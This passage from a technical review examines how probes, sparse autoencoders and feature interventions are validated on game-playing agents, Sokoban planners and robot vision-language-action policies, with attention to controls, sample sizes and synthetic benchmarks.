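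For each concept, the team fitted a sparse linear probe to the 16,384 activations of each of the network's 20 blocks, at many points during training. They measured r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicted on new positions. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on block 10 predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to predict from an early block and much harder to predict from later ones, so a study of the last layer alone would have missed them.

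The team also applied NMF, treating each square of each position as a sample of 256 numbers, much as Hilton and colleagues did with screen positions. They extracted 36 components per block, 720 in all, and inspected them on 50 randomly chosen positions. Inspecting random positions is safer than inspecting only the strongest examples, which made one CoinRun direction look like a pure buzzsaw detector.

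Some components were easy to interpret. One in the first block marked squares that a player's pieces could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away. Longer moves appeared in later blocks, as expected in a convolutional network, where each layer passes information only between nearby squares. A component in block 3 counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most components in the later blocks remained unexplained. The team suggests that it may have used the wrong number of components, that activations may no longer line up with squares, or that the components may be too complex to understand on their own. It adds that even a plausible interpretation needs quantitative validation.

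### Coverage and board reconstruction

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced two such quantitative tests for SAEs. It used two small language models, one trained on 20 million random Othello games and the other on 16 million human chess games. The results may not carry over to policy networks, because both models learned to predict the next part of a game transcript rather than to win, and the Othello games contained no strategy. But the models provide a stricter test than AlphaZero in one respect, since they must infer the board from a list of moves, while AlphaZero receives it as input.

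The properties to find were whether a particular piece was on a particular square. That gives 64 × 12 = 768 properties in chess and 64 × 2 = 128 in Othello. If P is a latent's precision (the share of its firings for which the property holds) and R is its recall (the share of cases with the property in which it fires), then

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R)

**Coverage** is the F₁ of the best latent for each property, averaged over all properties. **Board reconstruction** combines latents. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent with a precision of at least 95% for some property. In 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property held whenever at least one of its latents fired, then computed the F₁ of the whole predicted board. The table gives the best scores for each method.

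| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs reconstructed boards well despite mediocre coverage, which suggests that they often split a property among several latents. Suppose four latents each fire in a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and in no other positions. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so coverage for this property is only 0.4, even though the four together identify the knight every time. This resembles the split cells in calcium imaging, although each latent might be a meaningful feature, such as a knight on f3 with a particular pawn structure.

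The SAE's Othello coverage score of 0.52 is not far above what a useless latent would get. Over a whole game, discs fill about half the board on average, so a given color occupies a given square about 27% of the time. A latent that fired in every position would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.27, for an F₁ of roughly 0.4. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties hold at once, so the same latent would score at most 0.08 on average. The SAE's chess score of 0.48 is therefore much better evidence than its Othello score.

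SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and of how well they preserve the model's predictions, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban allows a harder test, because researchers can look in the network for moves the agent has not made yet. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of how the game works. The agent's network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers per square, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move.

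The researchers probed for two concepts at every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never, and the labels came from the rest of the episode. A probe that used only the 32 numbers at the square did far better than one that used the network's raw input for that square, which encodes what the square contains. Adding the eight neighboring squares helped the raw-input probe considerably but the other probe very little, so the agent appears to store its plan for each square at that square. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved during the wait, as if the agent were still planning.

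To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations at squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. Each success rate is a percentage of 200 levels, averaged over five sets of vectors.

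| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. For the agent's route, their standard deviation was about as large as their average, so some must have worked often and others hardly ever. They may have done well because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. The result for boxes in layer 3 is the clearest evidence, because random vectors rarely worked there. The researchers also marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to plan the rest, which would be hard to explain if the vectors simply forced individual moves.

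In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler description of the plan in another agent with the same architecture. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory and classified 59 as path channels, most of which are active at a square when the agent or a box will leave it in a particular direction. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step, while letting them respond to the current image, lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

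The team then tried to change the agent's action by altering either the path channels or the directions found by probes. For box movements, the channels worked 86.3% of the time and the probes 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The team attributes the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Suppose two channels carry the plan with equal and independent noise, but later layers read only one of them. The best probe weights both equally, so adding a vector of length one along the probe's direction changes the channel that later layers read by only 0.71.

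The team also used the theory to predict that strengthening the weights that extend a path from one square to the next would let the agent hold longer plans. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 levels to solve a 40 × 40 level. The main findings held for four other training runs.

### Agents that infer a hidden rule

In the Game of Hidden Rules, the property of interest isn't visible on the board. An agent assigns objects to four buckets, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects each choice. In the version that *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* studies, one of two rules applies. For example, the first sends circles to bucket 0 and squares to bucket 2, while the second sends circles to bucket 1 and squares to bucket 0. No shape goes to the same bucket under both rules, so a single attempt is enough to identify the rule. The trained agent typically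 tries one rule and switches to the other if its first move fails.

The study measures how well an SAE's latents match the shape and bucket that the agent chose. The precision of latent j for concept c is

P(c is present | zⱼ > 0)

For each concept, the study groups all latents above a precision threshold and computes the group's recall, the share of decisions with the concept on which at least one latent fires. At a threshold of 0.8, recall was 78.5% for shapes and 100% for buckets, but the groups' precision was only 72.2% and 51.3%. Combining latents can lower precision because they may make different mistakes. Suppose ten latents fire on the same eight decisions with the concept, and each also fires on two decisions without it that no other latent fires on. Each latent has a precision of 80%, but the group fires on eight decisions with the concept and 20 without it, a precision of 29%.

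The study reports no random baseline, which is needed because even meaningless latents can have high recall. If an SAE had 10,000 latents that each fired on one random decision out of 10,000, every latent would have 100% precision for the shape and bucket in its decision. About 63% of decisions would have at least one latent that fires, so recall would be about 63% at every threshold. The real SAE had more than 8,700 latents and the study used 10,000 decisions, so rare latents could inflate its scores. Choosing the latents on one set of decisions and scoring them on another, as Karvonen and colleagues did for board reconstruction, would prevent this.

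These scores also don't directly test whether the SAE found the hidden rule. The evidence for that comes from individual latents. One fires at the start of episodes when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is guessing. Another fires when the agent sends a square to bucket 2, and those moves consistently succeed. This fits a guess-and-switch strategy, but the study reports no interventions. Because the agent usually guesses the second rule, a good test would be to suppress the latents for the first rule just after a rejection and see whether the agent fails to switch. The study notes that it covers only two closely related rules and that its evidence about the agent's behavior is qualitative. The SAE's action-predicting objective may also have produced some of the matches.

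### Information that a network doesn't use

A probe can accurately decode information that the network does not use. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe earlier work on an Othello network trained on championship games. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board. Cao and colleagues conclude that researchers may be able to decode the board almost perfectly from a network that has mostly memorized typical move sequences.

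A probe may learn to compute a concept itself rather than read it from the network. Control tasks test for this by training the same kind of probe to predict arbitrary labels. If it succeeds, its success on a real concept is little evidence that the network represents that concept. McGrath and colleagues gave every chess position a random number as a control. This is a weak test when the probe is scored on new positions, because the random numbers follow no pattern that it could have learned. A harder control would assign a random number to each type of piece and label every position with the number of the piece on e4. A probe could learn that rule and apply it to new positions. But even if a probe predicts a real concept much better than such arbitrary labels, the network may not use that concept in its decisions.

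Applying a probe or SAE to an untrained network measures how much it can extract from the input and the architecture alone. In Othello, for example, every move in the transcript identifies a square that now has a disc on it, and random weights preserve some of that information. The low reconstruction scores for untrained networks therefore show that training made the board much easier to read. The comparison can't show whether training produced this information because the network uses it or as a by-product of something else the network needs.

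Interventions directly test whether a network uses a concept, but they can push the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its behavior may not reflect how it plays normal games. Changing one concept can also change others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its king to check. Changing the position so that the opponent can no longer capture the queen would also change whether the king is in check, along with many other concepts.

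Researchers can check an intervention by comparing its effect with that of a real change to the board. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* with Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays to win. They decomposed its layers with methods closely related to SAEs. In one position, White could checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. The researchers suspected that a white pawn on g2 was making this probability too low.

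| | Queen takes h7 (checkmate) | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Pawn removed from the board | 91.7% | 0.26% | 0.61% |
| Pawn feature removed at g2 | 90.6% | 1.20% | 0.28% |

Removing the feature had almost the same effect as removing the pawn, so the intervention probably did not work by disrupting the network in some unrelated way. This is strong evidence, but the case is easy because the feature comes from the first layer and detects the player's own pawns, so removing it is close to editing the input. For a feature such as "the king is unsafe," no single change to the board would provide such a clean comparison.

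### Features missing from the list

All these scores depend on the researchers' list of concepts, and a correct feature can get a low score because the list describes it badly. The latents of Karvonen and colleagues usually represented pieces relative to the player to move, such as "my king" instead of "the white king." Suppose a latent fires exactly when the player to move has a king on g1, but the list contains only "white king on g1." The latent doesn't fire for White's king on Black's turns, so its recall is about 50% and its F₁ about 0.67. The researchers avoided this problem by using only positions with White to move, which they could do because they already knew what kind of feature to expect.

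A low score can also reflect a real difference between the network and the human concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where the prediction was too favorable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search plays out the exchange before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's network does need to account for them, because its search may stop halfway through an exchange. The probe's largest errors were therefore partly a sign that the network had learned something sensible.

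Lin and colleagues tested their interpretations by writing a rule for each feature and measuring its precision and recall. A feature for the opponent's knights scored 100% on both. A feature for tactics in which a check forces the loss of a rook or queen had 71.5% precision but only 11.6% recall. The team suggests that this feature covers a narrower class of tactics than the rule. If so, a narrower rule should raise recall without lowering precision. If no such rule exists, the interpretation may be wrong. The team could not interpret some features, so it had no rules to test for them.

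Reporting on features in an arbitrary order at least shows how common such cases are. *Chessformer* (2026) labels the first 20 features from each layer of its decomposition by the positions that activate them most, which gives a roughly unbiased sample. But the labelers still have to recognize the pattern in those positions.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searches AlphaZero's activations for sparse directions instead of starting from a list of human concepts, so it can find useful knowledge that no such list contains. It keeps a concept only if another AI agent can learn it and it appears new compared with human games. The researchers then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles illustrating the concepts to test whether people could understand and apply them. Teaching a concept shows that it is useful to the student, but not that AlphaZero relies on it. The method may also discard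 a feature that AlphaZero uses if another agent can't learn it.

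## Robot policies: removing features while the robot acts

Lin and colleagues could compare removing a pawn feature with removing the pawn itself, but robot researchers rarely have such an exact comparison. They usually remove a feature, let the robot keep acting, and count how often it still completes its task.

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Two of these policies appear in most of the studies below. OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, writes each movement as seven tokens. Each token selects one of 256 bins for one part of the movement, such as how far the hand moves sideways. π0.5 combines a vision-language model called PaliGemma with a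 smaller network, the action expert, which refines random noise in several steps into a sequence of upcoming movements.

### Training an SAE on a robot policy

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on both policies. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, many of which involve picking up an object and putting it somewhere. They ran each policy 50 times per task and recorded the activations of selected layers, treating every token as a separate sample. They trained a separate SAE for each suite and layer, with about 64 latents active at a time.

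Before removing any features, the team replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the robot act. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, yet the robot never completed a task. A small error can move an action token into the wrong bin, and these mistakes build up as the robot acts. The robot completed some tasks only when the reconstruction was used in layer 31, the last layer tested, where it succeeded 34.8% of the time compared with 68.0% normally. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept at least 95% success at every layer tested.

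Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar gap when they averaged the action expert's tokens before applying the SAE. Explained variance stayed above 95%, but π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

To avoid reconstruction errors, Jin and colleagues changed only the part of the activation vector h that belongs to the chosen latent:

h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢdᵢ

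Here zᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. An α of 0 removes the feature completely, 0.6 removes 40% of it, and values above 1 amplify it.

### Acting in a closed loop

In a language model, a researcher can remove a feature and measure how the probability of the next word changes. The equivalent test for a robot would compare a single movement with and without the feature, but this can understate or overstate how much the removal harms the robot's performance. Suppose the removal gives each step a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake. The effect on any one movement would look negligible, but only 37% of 100-step episodes would avoid such a mistake. Conversely, a removal that moves the hand two centimeters off course may do no harm, because the next camera image shows the error and the policy corrects it.

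A closed-loop test captures both effects, but it is harder to interpret. After the first altered movement, the camera shows a scene that the original run never reached. Later activations then differ because of the edit and the new scene.

Jin and colleagues measured how the duration of an edit affects task success. On 12 tasks, they reran episodes that π0.5 had previously completed, this time removing one highly ranked action-expert feature. The success rate was 16.7% when they removed the feature throughout the episode, 71.1% when they removed it only for the last 30 steps before the original completion time, and 83.9% when they removed it only for the last 10. Removing a random feature for the last 30 steps gave a success rate of 91.7%. Much of the damage from a full-length edit may therefore come from accumulated errors.

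### Ranking features by events

Testing each of the thousands of latents in a simulator takes a lot of compute, so Jin and colleagues first looked for key moments in the robot's behavior, without using the SAE. A program approximated the path of the robot's hand with as few straight segments as possible within a fixed error, and the corners became keyframes. It then grouped similar keyframes from the same task into events, such as approaching a bowl or releasing it.

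They then ranked the latents in three ways:

- The event-aligned ranking looks for a change in activation near a keyframe: a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.
- The window-mean ranking uses the average activation within five steps of a keyframe.
- The task-mean ranking uses the average activation over all steps.

A latent that stays at 10 throughout an episode scores zero on the first ranking and high on the other two. One that jumps from 0 to 2 whenever the gripper closes ranks high on the first but may be far down the other two.

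The baseline was a random sample of live latents (those that fire in at least one episode) that none of the three rankings had selected. This is stricter than sampling from the whole dictionary, because more than 90% of the latents in OpenVLA's layer 31 never fire, and removing them would do nothing.

### Three responses to complete removal

The team removed the top five latents of each ranking from OpenVLA and the top three from π0.5, one at a time. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points. For π0.5, it shows the range across four layers.

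| | Normal success (%) | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, PaliGemma | 96.7–96.8 | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4 | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a latent's activity predicted its importance better than its average strength did. The event-aligned list shared 5% of its members with each of the other two lists, which were nearly identical. No single latent mattered much in PaliGemma, but removing almost any highly ranked latent from the action expert stopped the robot from completing tasks.

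Jin and colleagues interpret the action-expert result as a sign of broad sensitivity, not as evidence of event-specific features. If the features had separate roles in particular events, removing them by the event-aligned ranking should have had a distinct effect, but removing them by any of the three rankings caused a collapse.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The team took the top latent for each of 30 events and suppressed it both in the task where the event occurred and in a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In the action expert, with only 30% of the activation removed, success fell by 24.0 points in the original task and 26.9 in the other. The latents may serve movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. But a real grasping feature would also affect every task that involves grasping,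 so this experiment can't rule out event-specific features. A more precise test would remove the latent only while the robot reaches, then only while it grasps, and record which movement fails.

### Partial removal and amplification

The action expert responded abruptly to partial removal, with the success rate rising from near zero to normal over a narrow range of α between 0 and 1. Success rates don't capture changes in how the robot performs a task, so the team also measured how high it lifted a bowl. Of the 12 latents they tried, two raised the lift by 6.1 and 7.2 centimeters when each was amplified by 50%, and every episode still succeeded. One of the two came from the random sample.

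The team later tested two other latents on new starting positions. Amplifying one raised the bowl 0.9 centimeters higher than it went with no edit and 2.2 centimeters higher than amplifying a random latent did. Amplifying the other raised a milk carton no higher than amplifying a random latent did. Single latents can evidently adjust a movement, but the rankings don't reliably identify which ones will.

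### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose a policy normally succeeds in 95% of episodes, and removing a feature lowers this to 90%. In 50 episodes, the expected number of failures rises from 2.5 to 5, a difference that chance could easily produce. For an 80% probability of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 431

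episodes with the feature and another 431 without it. The first factor comes from the chosen error rates, and the second adds the variances of a single episode under the two conditions. For a policy that normally succeeds in 68% of episodes, as OpenVLA does, the same 5-point drop requires about 1,400 episodes per condition.

Jin and colleagues ran five episodes per task for each latent. Each suite has its own SAE, so each latent was tested in 50 episodes, enough to reveal a collapse but not a 5-point drop. Pooling the five latents and four suites gives 1,000 episodes per ranking for OpenVLA. If we treat these episodes as independent, the event-aligned drop from the baseline is nearly seven standard errors, but the window-mean drop is about 1.5.

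Starting the edited and unedited policies from the same positions reduces the number of episodes needed to compare them. If the edit turns 6% of episodes from success to failure and 1% from failure to success, about 217 starting positions, each run once with each policy, are enough to detect the difference. For policies like π0.5, both runs should also use the same random noise.

Episodes can also be less independent than they look. Grant and colleagues found 25 consecutive random seeds on which π0.5 failed every time, while the neighboring groups of 25 produced 23 and 20 successes. They attribute the failures to particular object arrangements. Results from such a group should count as much less than 25 independent pieces of evidence.

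Testing many features also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 300 features that do nothing, about 15 will appear to have an effect at the 5% level. If removing any one of 30 features lowers success by 5 points and the other 270 do nothing, the experiment above will find about 24 of the 30 plus 14 of the others, so more than a third of the reported features will be wrong. Correcting for the number of tests, as Hyvärinen and Ramkumar do for ICA components, raises the number of episodes needed to about 1,170 per condition, or some 350,000 for all the features, compared with about 420,000 in Grant and colleagues' entire study of six policies.

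A less demanding approach is to screen features with few episodes and then retest the best ones on new starting positions. Jin and colleagues did this for the last action-expert layer on one suite. Across the original SAE and two newly trained ones, removing the top latents lowered success by an average of 67.0 to 88.7 points, compared with 69.4 originally. The drop is clearly not due to chance, though it could still have an uninteresting cause.

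### Large features and unfamiliar activations

One such cause is the size of the edit. Removing a latent moves the activation vector by zᵢ times the length of dᵢ. If two latents have directions of equal length and typical activations of 20 and 1, removing the first moves the vector 20 times as far, whatever the latents represent. The window-mean and task-mean rankings favor strongly active latents, so removing a random live latent is usually a much smaller edit.

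In layer 5 of the action expert, only about 152 of the 1,024 latents are live, and 64 are active at a time, so the average live latent is active 42% of the time, compared with about 2% in OpenVLA's layer 31. This difference may also help explain why removing even random latents from layer 5 caused a 23.4-point drop.

To control for edit size, Jin and colleagues removed 40% of a selected latent's activation and compared this with equally large edits along other directions. In the last action-expert layer, the SAE edit lowered success from 99.0% to 77.0%. An edit along a principal component lowered it to 79.5%, within the margin of error of the SAE result, and one along a random direction to 89.0%. Nearly half of the SAE edit's effect could therefore come from its size alone. In OpenVLA, none of these smaller edits had a detectable effect, so the 19-point drop from complete removal, the best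 evidence for event-aligned features, still lacks a control of equal size. Removing random live latents with matching strength and firing rate would provide one.

Large edits can also produce activations that never occur in normal operation. Grant and colleagues measured this in a related experiment. They recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them during another. The inserted activations were much further than natural ones from the center of the distribution of natural activations, and at one layer only 0.4% fell within the range that contains 95% of natural activations. Even so, the robot followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

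Random vectors of the same length were at least as far from normal activations. They cut success from 95% to 30% on one suite and from 92% to 0% on another, but the resulting movements resembled the recorded task no more often than chance. So unfamiliar activations can easily make a robot fail, but they don't explain why it performs another specific task.

A specific change in behavior is therefore better evidence than a lower success rate. In a test on a physical arm, Grant and colleagues moved an object 10 to 15 centimeters after making the recording. In all 50 trials, the edited policy reached for the object's old position.

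### Backup features

A feature can also seem unimportant because another feature takes over its role, as may have happened when the CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after a weight edit. Grant and colleagues report that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of combinations of concept and task, depending on the policy. They infer that the policies spread concepts across several features. However, some of the features may be unused, and small samples can hide real effects. For example, if an edit lowers the success rate to 90%, a test of five episodes will still show no failures 59% of the time.

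Removing several features together can reveal backups. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active latents from PaliGemma's first layer, success fell by 15.5 to 89.8 points, depending on the suite, with an average of about 46. Removing one random latent at a time had lowered success by only 0.7 points on average, so removing 16 would lower it by about 11 if the effects added up. Backups would produce such a gap, but the joint edit is also a larger disturbance and could push the network into an unfamiliar state. A random edit of the same size would help separate these explanations. Searching for specific backups takes many tests, since even 300 features form 44,850 pairs.

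### Warning signs of failure

Some studies use sparse features to predict failures instead of causing them. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long tasks and held out 95 episodes for testing. They scored their predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. Across all held-out frames, the predictor reached 0.81 with SAE latents and 0.80 with the original dense activations.

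A warning is useful only while the robot can still recover. To find the point of no return, the team restored saved simulator states and let the policy continue four times from each. They defined the point as the earliest tested state from which all four attempts failed, as did all attempts from every later tested state. Before this point, the SAE predictor scored 0.71 and the dense one 0.65, with overlapping margins of error. At one alarm threshold, the SAE predictor caught 88% of failures in time but also raised an alarm in 64% of successful episodes. A stricter threshold reduced these figures to 33% and 14%.

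The task alone would also predict success fairly well, because success rates ranged from 12% to 80% across tasks. Ranking the 500 episodes by their task's success rate gives an AUROC of 0.70. Scoring predictions within each task would show how much the activations add. Jin and colleagues included a task-only baseline in a similar test, using averages over whole episodes. On the suite of long tasks, the task alone gave 54% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy on successes and failures), SAE latents 79% and dense activations 89%. The latents therefore contained information beyond the task, but less than the dense activations did.

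Rogers and colleagues also searched for individual latents linked to failure. For several, 29 of the 30 episodes with the strongest activation failed. For three of these latents, all 30 episodes came from the task with 12% success. A random 30 of that task's 50 episodes would include at most one success about 3% of the time, so a search through 2,048 latents could easily find a few such cases by chance. A fourth latent is more convincing because its failures span four tasks. The team did not intervene on any of these latents and describes them as markers of the outcome, not causes.

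### Named features as failure detectors

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) specifies features in advance so that it can measure them against known values, whereas researchers often name a latent by looking at the episodes where it fires most strongly. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach with SAEs by fixing a list of concepts, such as "gripper closing next". They name a latent after a concept only if its precision for that concept is at least 90%, and the name must then pass the same test on new episodes.

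Their failure detector tracks how often the named latents have recently been active and how often they switch on and off. For OpenVLA, they fitted it on 108 episodes per suite and tested it on new starting positions and an unseen task. For π0.5 in simulation, they tested it on 77 failures and 88 successes. The real robot made only 41 attempts, so they tested each attempt with a detector fitted on the others. The table compares the main detector with one that uses dense activations, and includes a third policy, LingBot-VLA.

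| | AUROC, dense | AUROC, named latents | False alarms, dense (%) | False alarms, named latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three suites | 0.91–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 | 2–7 | 3–5 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6 | 3 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 | 4 | 4 |
| LingBot-VLA, ringing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13 | 13 |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13 | 0 |

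The named latents predict failure about as well as dense activations, and their names make an alarm easier to inspect. On the real robot, the margins of error for both detectors include chance performance. The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. A language model that described each failure using the active concepts identified the right type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

Ahmed and colleagues intervened on some of the named latents. In OpenVLA, holding one latent at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts. Without the edit, the figure was at most 25%, and holding other live latents at the same multiple of their maximum barely changed it. This is strong evidence that the named latents play a causal role in the arm's movement.

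In π0.5, raising a latent that predicted movement in one direction made the arm move the opposite way. Holding the latent high reduced movements in the predicted direction from 36% of steps to 6%, compared with 48% when random latents were held high. The team traced the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes movements, since directions found by ordinary probes pointed the wrong way too. This may be because the action expert repeatedly corrects a draft of the movement. Raising the latent might make the draft seem to go too far in that direction, so the network corrects it the other way. The team did not test whether changing the latents behind an alarm would prevent the failure.

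### Retraining a policy to suppress features

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to prevent "state hallucination," a failure in which a robot acts as if it had achieved something it hasn't. For example, it may close its gripper on empty air and then move to the destination with nothing in it. They looked for latents that were more active in failures with hallucinations than in other failures and in clean successes. Their method, SOUL, then retrains the policy to make the top five of these latents less active and five latents associated with success more active.

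For OpenVLA in simulation, the share of episodes with hallucinations fell from 70% to 44%, and success rose from 26% to 58%. For π0.5, hallucinations fell from 40% to 22.9%, and success rose from 41.9% to 54.3%. The percentages fit test sets of 50 and 105 episodes, respectively. If those were the sizes and the episodes were independent, OpenVLA's gain in success is well beyond chance, but π0.5's is only about 1.8 standard errors. In 50 episodes with a real robot, success without hallucinations rose by an average of 20 points.

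Gradient ascent, a standard unlearning method that trains the policy away from its actions in failed episodes, increased hallucinations and nearly eliminated success. The comparison shows that SOUL is the better training method, but not that the selected latents cause hallucinations, since retraining can change much else in the policy. The choice of latents does seem to matter. Average success was 34.0% before retraining, 42.7% after retraining with latents selected by their activity over the whole image, and 56.2% with latents selected by their activity in specific regions. The experiment lacks a control policy retrained in the same way to suppress five random live latents of similar strength.

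## Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a robot policy, so researchers can remove a latent and count the failures, but they can't compare the latent with them. They can make this kind of comparison on synthetic activations, which they generate by choosing a set of feature directions and adding up a few at a time. They then train an SAE on the sums and check whether it finds the original directions.

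### 3,200 random directions

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random unit vectors in a 100-dimensional space as the features. Each sample was a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths close to 1. In one version of the data, every feature was active in 0.625% of samples. In the other, the rates ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, since the features that SAEs find in language models also vary widely in frequency.

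The team tested four SAE designs, which differ in how they limit or organize the active latents:

- TopK keeps the 20 most active latents for each input.
- BatchTopK keeps the most active latents across a whole batch, with an average of 20 per input, so some inputs get more than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and silences it below that value.
- Matryoshka requires a small group of latents to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full set.

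Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, exactly matching the data. Researchers studying a real network know neither number. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

When the features occurred at equal rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200). When the rates were unequal, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

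Frequency accounts for much of the gap in the second case. Feature frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity. An SAE that found only these could explain around half the variance. Missing a feature that appears once in 100,000 samples barely reduces the variance explained.

When the features had equal rates, the SAEs could explain variance without finding any features because there were so many directions relative to the number of dimensions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for 12% of the vector's squared length. Twenty directions, chosen separately for each input, can account for most of the squared length even if none of them is a feature used to build that input.

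Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes a limit on the number of active latents for every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. They did not test this explanation. They consider TopK's lead an artifact of the simple setup, since TopK had no advantage on real activations.

### Harder or easier than a real layer

The features in this experiment are independent, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder. But their data are probably harder than a real layer in one respect. An SAE's encoder detects a feature by projecting the activations onto one direction. If k features of similar strength are active in d dimensions, the others add a random error to this projection, with a standard deviation of about √(k/d) times the strength of one feature. For 20 features in 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.45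 times that strength.

With an error of this size, even a perfect dictionary doesn't let the encoder reliably identify the active features. If the encoder reads along the 3,200 true directions, then by a rough calculation only about 7 of the 20 highest readings on a typical input belong to active features. The rest belong to some of the 3,180 inactive features and are high by chance.

The same team trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 80 to 320 active latents in a layer of 2,304 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features are active in that layer, but if the number is similar to the number of active latents, the error is between 0.19 and 0.37.

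*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measures crowding as the average absolute cosine between each feature and its most similar neighbor. This average depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. It is about 0.36 for the 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and it would take more than 10⁶⁰ random directions to be equally crowded in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension to match the size of real SAEs, but the same ratio produces much less overlap in a space with more dimensions.

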